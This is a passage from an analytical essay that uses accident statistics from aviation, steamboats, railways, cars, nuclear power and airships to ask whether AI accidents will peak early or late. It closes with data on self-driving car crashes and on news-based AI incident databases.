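The best-known modern series comes from *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT. They count boardings per passenger death, because this answers the question a traveller actually has: what is the chance of dying on this flight? The figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide results:

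| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and is now about 39 times lower than in 1968–1977.

The manufacturers' records are more useful for yearly deaths. Boeing has published a yearly summary of accidents to Western-built jets since 1969. Subtracting the totals in the 2002 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* from those in the 2026 edition splits the jet age into two parts. The second column is approximate because Boeing revised some old entries between the two editions.

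| | 1959–2001 | 2002–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 396 million | 602 million |
| Fatal accidents | 498 | 147 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 1.26 | 0.24 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| Deaths on board per year | 574 | 239 |

The fatal accident rate peaked well before the annual number of deaths. The rate was highest at the start of the jet age, and Boeing reports that it improved dramatically in the first decade. But jet accidents killed more people per year in 1992–2001 (671 on average) than in the 33 years before (545). The average later fell to about 112 a year in 2016–2025. If propeller airliners are included, the worst year for deaths worldwide was 1972, with well over 2,000. That was nearly 70 years after the Wrights' first flight and 20 years after the Comet first carried passengers.

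Traffic growth explains most of the gap. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) puts jet flights at 1.8 million in 1965, 8.3 million in 1975 and 35.2 million in 2025. Growth averaged about 17% a year from 1965 to 1975, partly because airlines were replacing propeller aircraft, and about 3% a year since. A 7% annual fall in risk is too small to offset 17% growth but more than offsets 3%. The accident count therefore peaks when growth slows, as the learning model predicts. AI use is still in its phase of fast growth. If it tripled every year and the accident rate fell only as quickly as aviation's did, the number of accidents would grow 2.8-fold each year.

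The Boeing totals also give a rough value for the learning exponent, b. Total departures grew about two and a half times while total fatal accidents grew by only 30%, which implies a b of about 0.7. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. Total flying to date rose by something like 45% between the middles of those two decades, so b was well above 1 over that period. Experience alone is unlikely to explain so steep a fall. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with better designs, which would have made flying safer even if traffic had not grown.

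A single year is weak evidence of the trend in airline safety. Airline deaths rose from 12 in 2017 to 473 in 2018, according to an MIT News article on an earlier paper by Barnett. Even experts have concluded too early that safety had stopped improving. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, once reported that improvement had stopped in 2003, but the risk per boarding in 2008–2017 was about a third of that in the previous decade.

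Even the death toll for 2025 differs between sources. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives 394 deaths in 8 fatal accidents, using figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* gives 420 deaths in 11. Boeing lists 83 deaths, including people on the ground and in another aircraft. It leaves out the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, the worst of the year, because investigators had not yet established a cause. Since counts vary this much in an industry where every crash is investigated, there is good reason to be very cautious about AI incident counts.

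### Did new generations of aircraft start badly?

If immature technology is dangerous, each new kind of aircraft should have more accidents at first. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The first entered service from 1952, and the second, with better autopilots, from 1964. The third, from 1980, had electronic displays and navigation computers. The fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and block those that would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

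Airbus's most recent ten-year averages for the four generations of aircraft are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. Each generation has been much safer than the last, but these figures can't show whether any generation started badly. Airbus begins each curve in the generation's tenth year and plots ten-year averages, so a terrible first year wouldn't be visible separately.

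Boeing used to publish the right chart for judging whether accidents come early or late, with accident rates plotted by years since introduction. It dropped the chart from its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* of July 2007, saying that the chart had become misleading because many other factors had shaped the curves. Charts of this kind tend to show a spike in the first year or two, when so few aircraft are flying that one crash can produce it. For this reason, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017) uses a dotted line for any year with under a million flights.

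Individual models give clearer evidence. The Airbus A320, which began the fourth generation in 1988, had three fatal crashes in its first four years. The Boeing 737 MAX had two in its first two years. It has since flown millions of times without another, which has brought its rate down to 0.27 fatal hull losses (aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair) per million departures. The rate for the 737 models before it is 0.08. But Boeing's 2026 tables show no hull losses for the 717, A380 or A220. Early fatal crashes were therefore common among aircraft that changed how pilots and computers share control, but many new models had none.

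Accident rates also rise at the end of an aircraft's life. In 1992–2001, first-generation jets had 27.2 accidents of all kinds per million departures, against 1.5 for the newest generation, according to Boeing. The five accidents involving first-generation jets in 2001 happened in Colombia (two), Brazil, Liberia and Congo, and most of the aircraft were old freighters. The fatal accident rate of second-generation jets once fell to about 0.7 per million flights, but averaged 1.86 in the ten years to 2016. These aircraft were older, but they had also moved to operators with less money and weaker supervision. Old AI software could follow the same path if careful companies replace it and careless ones keep it.

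### What lowered the rate, and when

Investigation and certification came first. From 1926 the US government licensed pilots, approved aircraft designs and investigated crashes. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a national authority with its own Air Safety Board (Higgins). The method was to wait for an accident, find the cause and change the equipment or the rules. When pilots kept landing with their wheels up, for example, manufacturers fitted an alarm. Higgins calls the loss of life under this method a "heavy price to pay", and puts civil aviation deaths since 1903 at about 185,000.

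Much of the improvement in safety from the 1950s on came from better machines. Jet engines broke down far less often than the piston engines they replaced. Later instruments helped prevent particular kinds of crash, such as those in which the crew unknowingly flies a sound aircraft into a hillside. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits navigation displays and terrain alarms with cutting these fatal crashes by 87% between the second and third generations of jets. It also credits fly-by-wire with cutting fatal losses of control in flight by 91% between the third and fourth.

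Airbus has an interest in the second claim, since it introduced fly-by-wire to the fourth generation and its aircraft make 79% of that generation's flights. Newer aircraft also tend to belong to richer airlines with better training, so the technology can't account for all of the improvement. The estimate also varies between editions, and the 2017 edition put the fall in losses of control at 75%.

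In the 1970s the industry recognised that crews were making avoidable mistakes in aircraft that were working properly. Airlines responded by teaching crew resource management, which covers how pilots share tasks and challenge each other's decisions. It became standard practice in the 1980s. In the 1990s the industry turned its attention to the organisations behind the crews.

The change most relevant to AI began with a forecast of more crashes. The US fatal accident rate stopped falling in the early 1990s, while the industry expected traffic to double in 15 to 20 years. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, recounts the fear that the public would notice the extra crashes. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. They agreed not to compete on safety, and pooled anonymous staff reports with flight-recorder data. Analysts could then see, for instance,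 that approaches to a certain runway were getting too fast, and act before anyone crashed.

It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. FlightGlobal attributes most of the gains to technology and more reliable equipment, and a final burst of improvement in the 1990s to this more anticipatory safety management. Barnett mentions collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators, but in his papers he measures the trend and doesn't try to explain it.

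Differences in safety between countries suggest that institutions matter a great deal, since airlines everywhere can buy the same aircraft and read the same accident reports. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018–2022 the death risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in each of the top two tiers, and in the third it was 36.5 times as high as in the first. The third tier is improving at about the same pace as the others, but it started so far behind that its risk today is roughly that of the safest countries 40 or 50 years ago.

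Reports of near misses also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Ma (2025), in *An 'aerial version of Moore's Law' has dramatically improved safety*, reports that American airports had seen a run of close calls in the preceding years. The regulator had set up a review team in 2023, which pointed to old technology and too few air traffic controllers, and both problems take years to fix. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* also notes IATA's complaint that late accident reports are holding back improvements.

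### How far AI resembles early aviation

Higgins thinks AI today resembles aviation in its early, much more dangerous years. Nearly all AI companies make some effort at safety, but each works largely alone and reacts to mistakes after they happen, as the first aircraft makers did. He proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and a button in every AI product that reports unsafe answers to both the company and a shared body.

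*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, modeled on American aviation records. McGregor argued that companies keep repeating each other's mistakes because the field has no collective memory, and credited aviation's shared records with much of its progress in safety. The paper cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger-mile since 1970, which is about twice the improvement per boarding, presumably in part because flights have become longer. One of the first entries in the database was the pair of 737 MAX crashes, so the two fields already overlap.

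Both papers are mainly arguments about what AI companies should do. Neither shows that AI accidents will follow aviation's timetable, and there are several reasons to doubt that they will.

#### Crashes are visible and AI failures often aren't

An airliner crash happens in one place and leaves wreckage, and professional investigators with legal powers examine it. When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit or gets a diagnosis subtly wrong, there is no wreckage to examine, and the person harmed may never learn that software was involved.

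The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The database's editors have asked companies for their own accounts since 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received any public response. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database falls short of its original purpose, though they find it useful for studying who accepts responsibility after an AI failure.

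The reply is that governments created aviation's investigators decades after the first crashes, and could do the same for AI. Richards and colleagues describe a case in which investigators were already in place. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, transport investigators published detailed findings, and a later study drew 24 sources of risk from them and other reports. The reply seems right to me for physical accidents, but it doesn't help with harm that nobody notices.

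#### Aircraft share one setting

McGregor acknowledges that the comparison is limited because aviation accidents share a "well-defined operational context", whereas people can apply AI to anything. Every airliner takes off, climbs, cruises and lands, so a lesson from one airline usually helps the others, but a lesson from a hiring tool may be useless to a hospital. In the learning model, this variety slows learning.

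This objection is weaker for AI systems that do one job. Self-driving taxis all use roads, follow traffic rules and have a few kinds of crash in common, and their developers can count miles as airlines count departures. The objection holds for general-purpose agents, and a single accident rate for all AI may be about as uninformative as one for all machines.

#### The physics stays the same, but AI models change

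What Farnborough learned about metal fatigue in 1954 is still true. Findings about one AI model may not hold for the next.

Aircraft change too, and the A320 and the 737 MAX both introduced new causes of crashes. Accident rates still fell from one generation to the next, because designers kept the old lessons while adding new technology. But they had time to do so, since Airbus's four generations began 8 to 16 years apart. Airbus's statisticians wait ten years before they plot a generation's accident rate, and an AI model is usually obsolete long before that. Some lessons do carry over between AI models, such as limiting what an agent can delete or keeping a backup, because they don't depend on how the model works internally.

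#### One flaw can be everywhere at once

Every early Comet had the same weak cabin, but metal fatigue brought the aircraft down one at a time, so the airline could ground the rest. A faulty AI update can reach millions of users within hours, and a single unusual event, such as a market panic, might trigger the fault in many places at once. There might then be no time to investigate the first accident before many more happened.

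Copying also spreads repairs, which gives AI an advantage over aviation. Airbus has a system that warns pilots when they are about to overrun the runway. Technology to prevent such accidents has been available for more than 18 years, but only 18% of the world fleet carried the Airbus system in 2025. An AI company can correct a model on its own servers for every user in a day. It can't do this for models that people have downloaded and run themselves, and it can't correct a fault until somebody notices it.

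These differences affect the timing in opposite ways. Hidden failures and constant new models slow learning, which keeps the accident rate high for longer and makes a late peak in the number of accidents more likely. Shared flaws make any early accident more likely to be large.

### Does safety have to come from deployment?

Some people draw a different lesson from the same history. They think engineers can learn only so much before a technology is in use, and that accidents are valuable because they supply detailed, real failures that researchers can reproduce and guard against. If so, pausing AI development until the technology is safe would be pointless, because nobody could make it safe without using it. The Comet seems to support this view, because its crashes revealed a fault that de Havilland's laboratory test had missed.

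But investigators at Farnborough reproduced the failure in a tank on the ground, using equipment that engineers could have built before the aircraft carried passengers. The crashes gave investigators reason to distrust the earlier test, but engineers could have found the weakness without them. A fatigue test on an undamaged, complete cabin would probably have revealed it in 1952.

Since 1997, fatal accidents have become too rare to teach the industry much, but the rate has kept falling, with help from lessons from near misses and data from ordinary flights. Airlines do get this information from deployment, so the argument is right that use matters, but it is wrong to treat accidents as necessary. An AI company could likewise learn from logged errors, blocked actions and user reports, if it keeps and reviews the records.

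Aviation could also learn from crashes because the damage from each one was limited. The worst killed hundreds of people, but the rest of the industry survived and could use the investigators' findings. Most AI accidents so far have been limited in the same way. Whether future ones will be depends on what people connect the systems to, and the history of aircraft is little help in predicting that.

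## Railways, cars, nuclear power and airships: is the early peak general?

In aviation, the accident rate was highest near the start, but yearly deaths peaked nearly 70 years after the first flight. Steamboats, cars and nuclear reactors have records long enough to check whether this pattern is usual, and railways have at least a well-documented series of disasters. Passenger airships, which people like to compare with AI, disappeared too soon to show a long-term trend.

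### Steamboats and railways

Robert Fulton opened the first commercially successful steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807. By the 1820s steamboats were also common on the Mississippi and Ohio, and their boilers kept exploding. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) uses traffic estimates to give rates of explosions and deaths on these western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860. The rates are per person-mile (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile), so multiplying the death rate by the traffic gives the yearly deaths.

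| | 1825–1829 | 1848–1852 | 1853–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-miles per year | 90 million | 1.7 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Explosions per 100 million person-miles | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Deaths per 100 million person-miles | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| Deaths per explosion | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Deaths per year | 18 | 180 | 72 |

Explosions per mile fell by nearly four fifths between the first two periods. Deaths per mile fell only by about half, because boats had become larger and more crowded and each explosion killed more people. Since traffic grew 19-fold, yearly deaths rose tenfold. The most dangerous single year per mile was 1830, and the deadliest was 1838, with about 280 deaths. (The traffic figure for 1830 repeats the one for 1828, probably by mistake, but 1830 would still be the worst year with a plausible correction.)

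Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning to save time, the water level sank, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Pumps that ran independently of the main shaft solved this problem and became common shortly before 1852.

Some of the learning came from experiments. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, and its researchers blew some up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and people were still confused about what caused explosions a decade later.

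Rules followed slowly. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states copied it, but a state's law applied only to travel within its borders, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains. Congress passed a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but gave no criteria for them. Inspectors' only income was fees from boat owners, and they often did the job carelessly or fraudulently. A second law, in 1852, required boilers to be tested each year with water at one and a half times their working pressure, and pilots and engineers to be licensed.

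Langlois and colleagues find no effect from the first law and a large one from the second. In 1853, explosions per mile were less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to about 40%, so much of the law's effect was to bring forward an improvement already under way. The historian John Burke had described the failure of an unregulated industry, which federal law then corrected. Langlois and colleagues answer that travel had been getting safer per mile from the beginning. Both accounts fit the numbers, since the toll rose while the risk per mile fell. The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of new pumps and better water gauges, which spread at almost the same time.

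The worst disaster came in April 1865, 13 years after the effective law, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis carrying more than six times its maximum number of passengers. *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025) gives estimates from 1,500 to over 1,800 dead, more than boiler explosions had killed on the western rivers in all of the 1850s.

The record for early railways is mostly a sequence of accidents and rules. In 1831 the boiler of the *Best Friend of Charleston*, one of the first American locomotives in regular service, exploded and fatally injured the fireman, who had reportedly held the safety valve shut because the hissing annoyed him. In May 1842 an axle broke on a crowded train from Versailles to Paris. At least 50 people died in the fire that followed, many because the railway had locked the carriage doors. French railways stopped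 locking passengers in, and the broken axle led engineers to study metal fatigue, which destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954.

Britain had government railway inspectors from 1840. They recommended better brakes and block signalling, which prevents two trains from being on the same stretch of track at once. Parliament made these compulsory on passenger lines only in 1889, after about 80 people died in an accident at Armagh in Ireland. Britain's worst railway accident, at Quintinshill in Scotland, killed more than 200 people in 1915, 85 years after the country's first regular steam passenger trains.

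### Cars

Cars have the longest official series, in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). These are its figures for some key years in the United States:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 85 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1952 | 514 | 36,088 | 7.03 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
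| 1992 | 2,247 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Deaths per mile driven peaked in 1909, while the total number of deaths peaked in 1972, when the rate per mile was about a tenth as high. The 1909 peak is doubtful because, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated the miles driven, so the figures for earlier years must have been reconstructed afterwards. Deaths per registered vehicle, which don't depend on mileage, also peaked early, in 1900, the first year in the series.

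Total miles driven since 1900 grew 54-fold between 1923 and 1972 while the death rate fell by a factor of 4.8, which implies a learning exponent, b, of about 0.4. From 1972 to 2024 the exponent was about 0.7. Both are below 1, so the learning model predicts a rising death toll for as long as traffic grows exponentially.

Around 1972, growth in driving slowed and the risk of death per mile began to fall faster. In the 20 years before, driving grew by 4.6% a year and the risk fell by 2.3% a year. In the 20 years after, driving grew by 2.9% a year and the risk fell by 4.5%. Either change alone would have narrowed the gap between the two rates, but deaths fell as far as they did because both happened together. The turn was partly luck. During the oil shortage of 1973–74, the government introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and deaths fell by 16% in a single year although Americans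 drove only 2.5% less. Annual deaths then rose back above 50,000 before falling for good in the 1980s.

Even a mature technology can become more dangerous for a while. The death rate rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021, and the number of deaths in 2024 was almost exactly the same as in 1992.

### Nuclear power

The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a public grid in 1954. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on a history of nuclear risk assessment, the first fifteen years of commercial operation were free of major accidents. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but little radiation escaped. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 people died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. In March 2011, a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima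 in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

The number of accidents in which a reactor core melted depends on which reactors are included and how much melting counts. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) leaves out military and experimental reactors and treats Fukushima as one accident. It finds four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) up to 2011, or one in 3,700. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 13,500 to one in 1,400. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) includes partial melts and several small early reactors, and counts ten in 14,500 reactor-years. Both rates are higher than the one in 20,000 that the official American safety study of 1975 predicted.

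#### Did the rate fall?

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object to averages of this kind because they assume that a reactor of 2010 is as dangerous as one of 1960. Most of the ten accidents in their data happened when there were few reactors. When they let the accident rate change over time, it falls by about 11% a year, a statistically significant trend.

But their results also depend heavily on the choice of model. Fukushima raises the estimated risk by 8% in the model with a constant rate, more than triples it in the model with a steady trend, and increases it tenfold in the model they prefer, which gives recent years more weight. A single accident can change the estimate this much because there are so few others.

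Smaller accidents are more numerous, so Rose and Sweeting also looked for learning in those. They found none in a list of 16 accidents published by *The Guardian*. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly chance of an accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. Total operating experience grew more than 150-fold over the same period, so b is only about 0.2.

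Escobar Rangel and Lévêque criticise Sovacool's list as incomplete and too heavily American. Rose and Sweeting confirm part of this. The list includes 54 accidents in the United States, when the rate in other countries would predict about 15. They can't tell whether American reactors are worse or American record-keeping is more thorough.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, expanded the list to 174 accidents and put a dollar cost on each. The number of accidents per operating reactor-year that cost at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped again after Chernobyl and has been roughly flat since.

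The trend in costs is less reassuring. The median accident in this group cost $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, but very expensive accidents became more common relative to moderate ones. In the later period, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the safety measures introduced after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. More thorough reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median, as they acknowledge, but it wouldn't explain Fukushima.

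Near misses give the most favourable picture. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used estimates of how likely each near miss at American plants was to have ended in core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by reactor-years gives an expected rate of core damage, which fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute the fall to new equipment and lessons from the accident. If so, nuclear power fits rather well with the claim that safety practice grows out of accidents.

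This estimate depends on engineers' models of how accidents unfold, and the American regulator's models had failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. One author also works at a nuclear plant. Still, near misses, unlike core melts, are numerous enough to show a trend. The direction of change matches Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's result, but its hundredfold size is much less certain.

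Operating experience may also help little with the accidents that matter most. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems. Operators can run a reactor well for decades without learning much about external hazards such as tsunamis.

### How long until the first disaster?

Goedecke compares AI with other technologies by the time between first public use and the first mass-casualty disaster, giving 17 years for railways and 11 for passenger flight. The table adds three more cases.

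| | First public use | First mass-casualty disaster | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats (boiler explosions) | 1807 | *Aetna* in New York harbour, 1824, 13 dead, if not earlier | 17 at most |
| Railways | 1825 | Versailles to Paris line, 1842, at least 50 dead | 17 |
| Passenger flight | 1908 | Verona, 1919, at least 12 dead | 11 |
| Passenger airships | 1910 | *Hindenburg*, 1937, 36 dead | 27 |
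| Nuclear power | 1954 | Chernobyl, 1986, about 30 dead within months | 32 |

Each number depends on the starting date and on which events are counted. Goedecke counts the railway interval from the opening of the Stockton and Darlington line in 1825, but regular passengers there travelled in horse-drawn coaches until 1833. Counting from 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line began running steam passenger trains, shortens the interval to 12 years. However, an experimental locomotive had already exploded at a colliery in County Durham in 1815, ten years before Goedecke's starting point, and killed more than a dozen people.

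The flight interval has a similar problem. The first passenger to die was Thomas Selfridge, four months after the first passenger flight. It took eleven years for a dozen people to die in one crash, mainly because aeroplanes rarely carried that many. Regular passenger airlines spread only after the First World War, and the Verona crash came within months of the first airlines. The interval would be much longer if the threshold were 50 deaths, as it is for railways, because no airliner of 1919 could carry 50 passengers.

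Cars don't fit in the table because they rarely kill more than a few people at once. The best-known exception, the crash at the 1955 Le Mans race, killed more than 80. By then over a million people had died on American roads, so someone waiting for a first big car disaster would have missed nearly all the harm.

Exposure is a bigger difficulty than definitions. Americans drove 100 million miles in 1900, and they now drive that far in 16 minutes. A year of early railways or early flight involved very little use by later standards, so it is a poor guide to a year of a technology that spreads quickly. If use triples every year, there is twice as much use in the fifth year as in the first four combined.

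Chance also affects when the first severe accident happens. If such accidents occur at random with a constant hazard and the first comes after 17 years, the true average wait could easily be anything from 6 years to over 300. The intervals can't be used to predict when a severe AI accident will happen. They do show that a dangerous technology can be in public use for a decade or more without a disaster, so a few quiet years for AI would be weak evidence that it is safe.

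### Did one accident end the airship?

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. The hydrogen that kept it aloft burned in about half a minute, in front of newsreel cameras. Of the 97 people on board, 62 survived. German airships had carried paying passengers since 1910 with no deaths among them, but this accident ended the service at once. Wooldridge uses the accident as the model for his warning about AI.

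But airships were already in decline. Britain had given up on them after the R101 crashed in France in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy's *Akron* crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73. The Navy lost the *Macon* two years later and built no more large rigid airships. Both American ships used helium, which doesn't burn, so replacing hydrogen would not have made airships safe in bad weather. Germany couldn't get helium anyway, because the United States controlled the supply and refused to sell it.

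Aeroplanes were also catching up. The *Hindenburg* took two to three days to cross the Atlantic, and on its last flight it had 61 crew for 36 passengers. Pan American began to carry passengers across the Pacific in flying boats in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939, and the Atlantic crossing took about a day. Without the fire, airships would probably have carried passengers for only a few more years.

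Other technologies survived equally shocking accidents. Ocean liners kept sailing after the *Titanic*, and airlines kept buying jets after the Comet. The difference seems to be whether people had a better alternative. If so, a single disaster could end an AI product or company, which customers can replace, much more easily than it could end AI as a whole.

Nuclear power is an intermediate case. Electricity companies had coal and gas to fall back on, and the number of reactors stopped growing around 1990, a few years after Chernobyl. Accidents were one reason and cost was another. After Fukushima, Japan temporarily shut down all its reactors. Accidents can therefore reduce exposure as well as result from it, and the growth model leaves out this feedback.

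### Which question does each case answer?

Early and late accidents can both be found in nearly all of these histories, depending on what one asks.

| | Accident rate highest | Yearly toll highest | First severe accident | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Early: 1830 | Later: 1838, or 1848–1852 over five years | By 1824, after 17 years at most | Late: 1865 |
| Railways | No early series | No early series | 1842, after 12 to 17 years | Late: 1915 in Britain |
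| Cars | Early: by 1909 | Late: 1972 | Deaths come a few at a time | Deaths come a few at a time |
| Nuclear power | Probably early: before 1980 | Early for core melts | 1979, after 25 years | Late: 1986 by deaths, 2011 by cost |
| Airships | Unknown | Unknown | 1937 for paying passengers, after 27 years | Late: 1933 |

The early-timing argument is strongest on accident rates, which support it in every case with usable data. The worst accident came late in every case where the question makes sense, usually because the machines had become larger, more crowded or more numerous. Trends in the yearly toll differed between cases. Steamboats and cars kept spreading as they became safer, so their tolls rose for decades. The number of reactors levelled off, and core melts became less frequent both in total and per reactor.

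### The cases people remember

Selection partly explains the pattern in the first column. Steamboats, railways, cars and airliners have long accident records because people kept using them, partly because they became safer. A technology that stayed as dangerous as it began would usually lose its customers or its licence before its record was long enough to show a trend. Airships were abandoned, and are in the table only because their end was filmed. The technologies that survived therefore don't show that accident rates always fall with experience, or that AI's will.

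The waiting times are also biased, because a table like this includes only technologies that have had a disaster. It leaves out those that have run for decades without one, such as passenger lifts and microwave ovens, so the average wait looks shorter than it should.

Memorable disasters also shape what governments do. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought Congress regulated steamboats more because of "the shock of individual disasters" than because of total losses or relative risks. Focusing on individual disasters can also mislead people about trends. In the 1980s the American public believed flying was becoming more dangerous when it was becoming safer.

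The table's largest omission is slow harm. Goedecke mentions the radium craze of the early twentieth century, when companies put radioactive material into face creams, soap and tableware. Asbestos is a clearer case for timing. Builders used it for most of the century, and because the cancers it causes take decades to appear, deaths in Britain stayed high long after the country banned it in 1999. There was no identifiable first disaster, and yearly deaths peaked when exposure had almost stopped. If AI's main harms resemble bad medical advice more than plane crashes, asbestos may be a better guide to their timing than anything in the table.

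A fairer comparison would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to their accidents, such as everything that needed a safety licence in a given year. Researchers could then track the use and harms of each one over time, including those that failed for reasons other than accidents.

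## Records of deployed AI: self-driving cars and incident databases

Self-driving cars are the only widely used kind of AI with public records of both accidents and how much it is used. Regulators require companies to report crashes, and use can be measured in miles driven. For chatbots, hiring software and AI agents, the public record is mostly a list of news stories. Researchers can therefore use the records on self-driving cars to check how well such a list reflects what happens.

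### News reports against official reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) compares 75 self-driving incidents from the news-based AI Incident Database with California's collision records. California makes every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads report each collision within ten days and its total miles once a year.

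The two records have little in common. The news-based list never has more than four incidents in a month, while the official one has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts is 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news can lag behind events, Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation they found was 0.199, still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

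The paper then sorted each month of both records into one of six phases borrowed from public health, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two records were in the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so either the dates or the month count is wrong.) In 46 of the months the phases could not match, because the database had no incidents while California had collisions every month.

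From December 2020 to November 2024, the period the mileage data cover, the number of news-reported incidents stayed flat, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not rising risk, drives the counts.

I think this is more than the data can support. A fall of 0.023 a month adds up to about 1.1 over four years. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, so the rate would have roughly halved. But the estimate comes from only 39 incidents, and the p-value is 0.274. If the rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep would still turn up about 27% of the time, so the data are compatible with both a halving and no improvement.

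The rate is also mismatched, because all the miles were driven in California but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Some incidents hardly involve self-driving, such as a failure of the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. It is also uncertain whether the count is flat, because over the full series from 2014, one of the paper's models shows no trend and another shows a significant rise of 44% roughly every three years.

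The study is much stronger evidence about the database than about the cars. If news reports miss most incidents in an industry that journalists watch closely, they probably miss at least as large a share of the less visible failures of software used inside companies.

### Crashes per million miles

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property and hurt nobody. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, although the number of crashes nearly doubled.

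The 2025 rate is uncertain because nobody has published that year's mileage for the whole industry. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage by scaling up the total announced by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the lower share and 7.5 using only the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so it seems fairly safe to say that the rate fell, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

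In the learning model, these figures imply a learning exponent, b, of about 0.6, close to the values for cars and airliners. That is below 1, which is consistent with the rise in the accident count. But two years is very little data, and the mix of companies changed between them. If a careful company grew faster than a careless one, the industry's accident rate would fall even if neither had learned anything.

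Waymo publishes the most detailed figures for a single fleet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.
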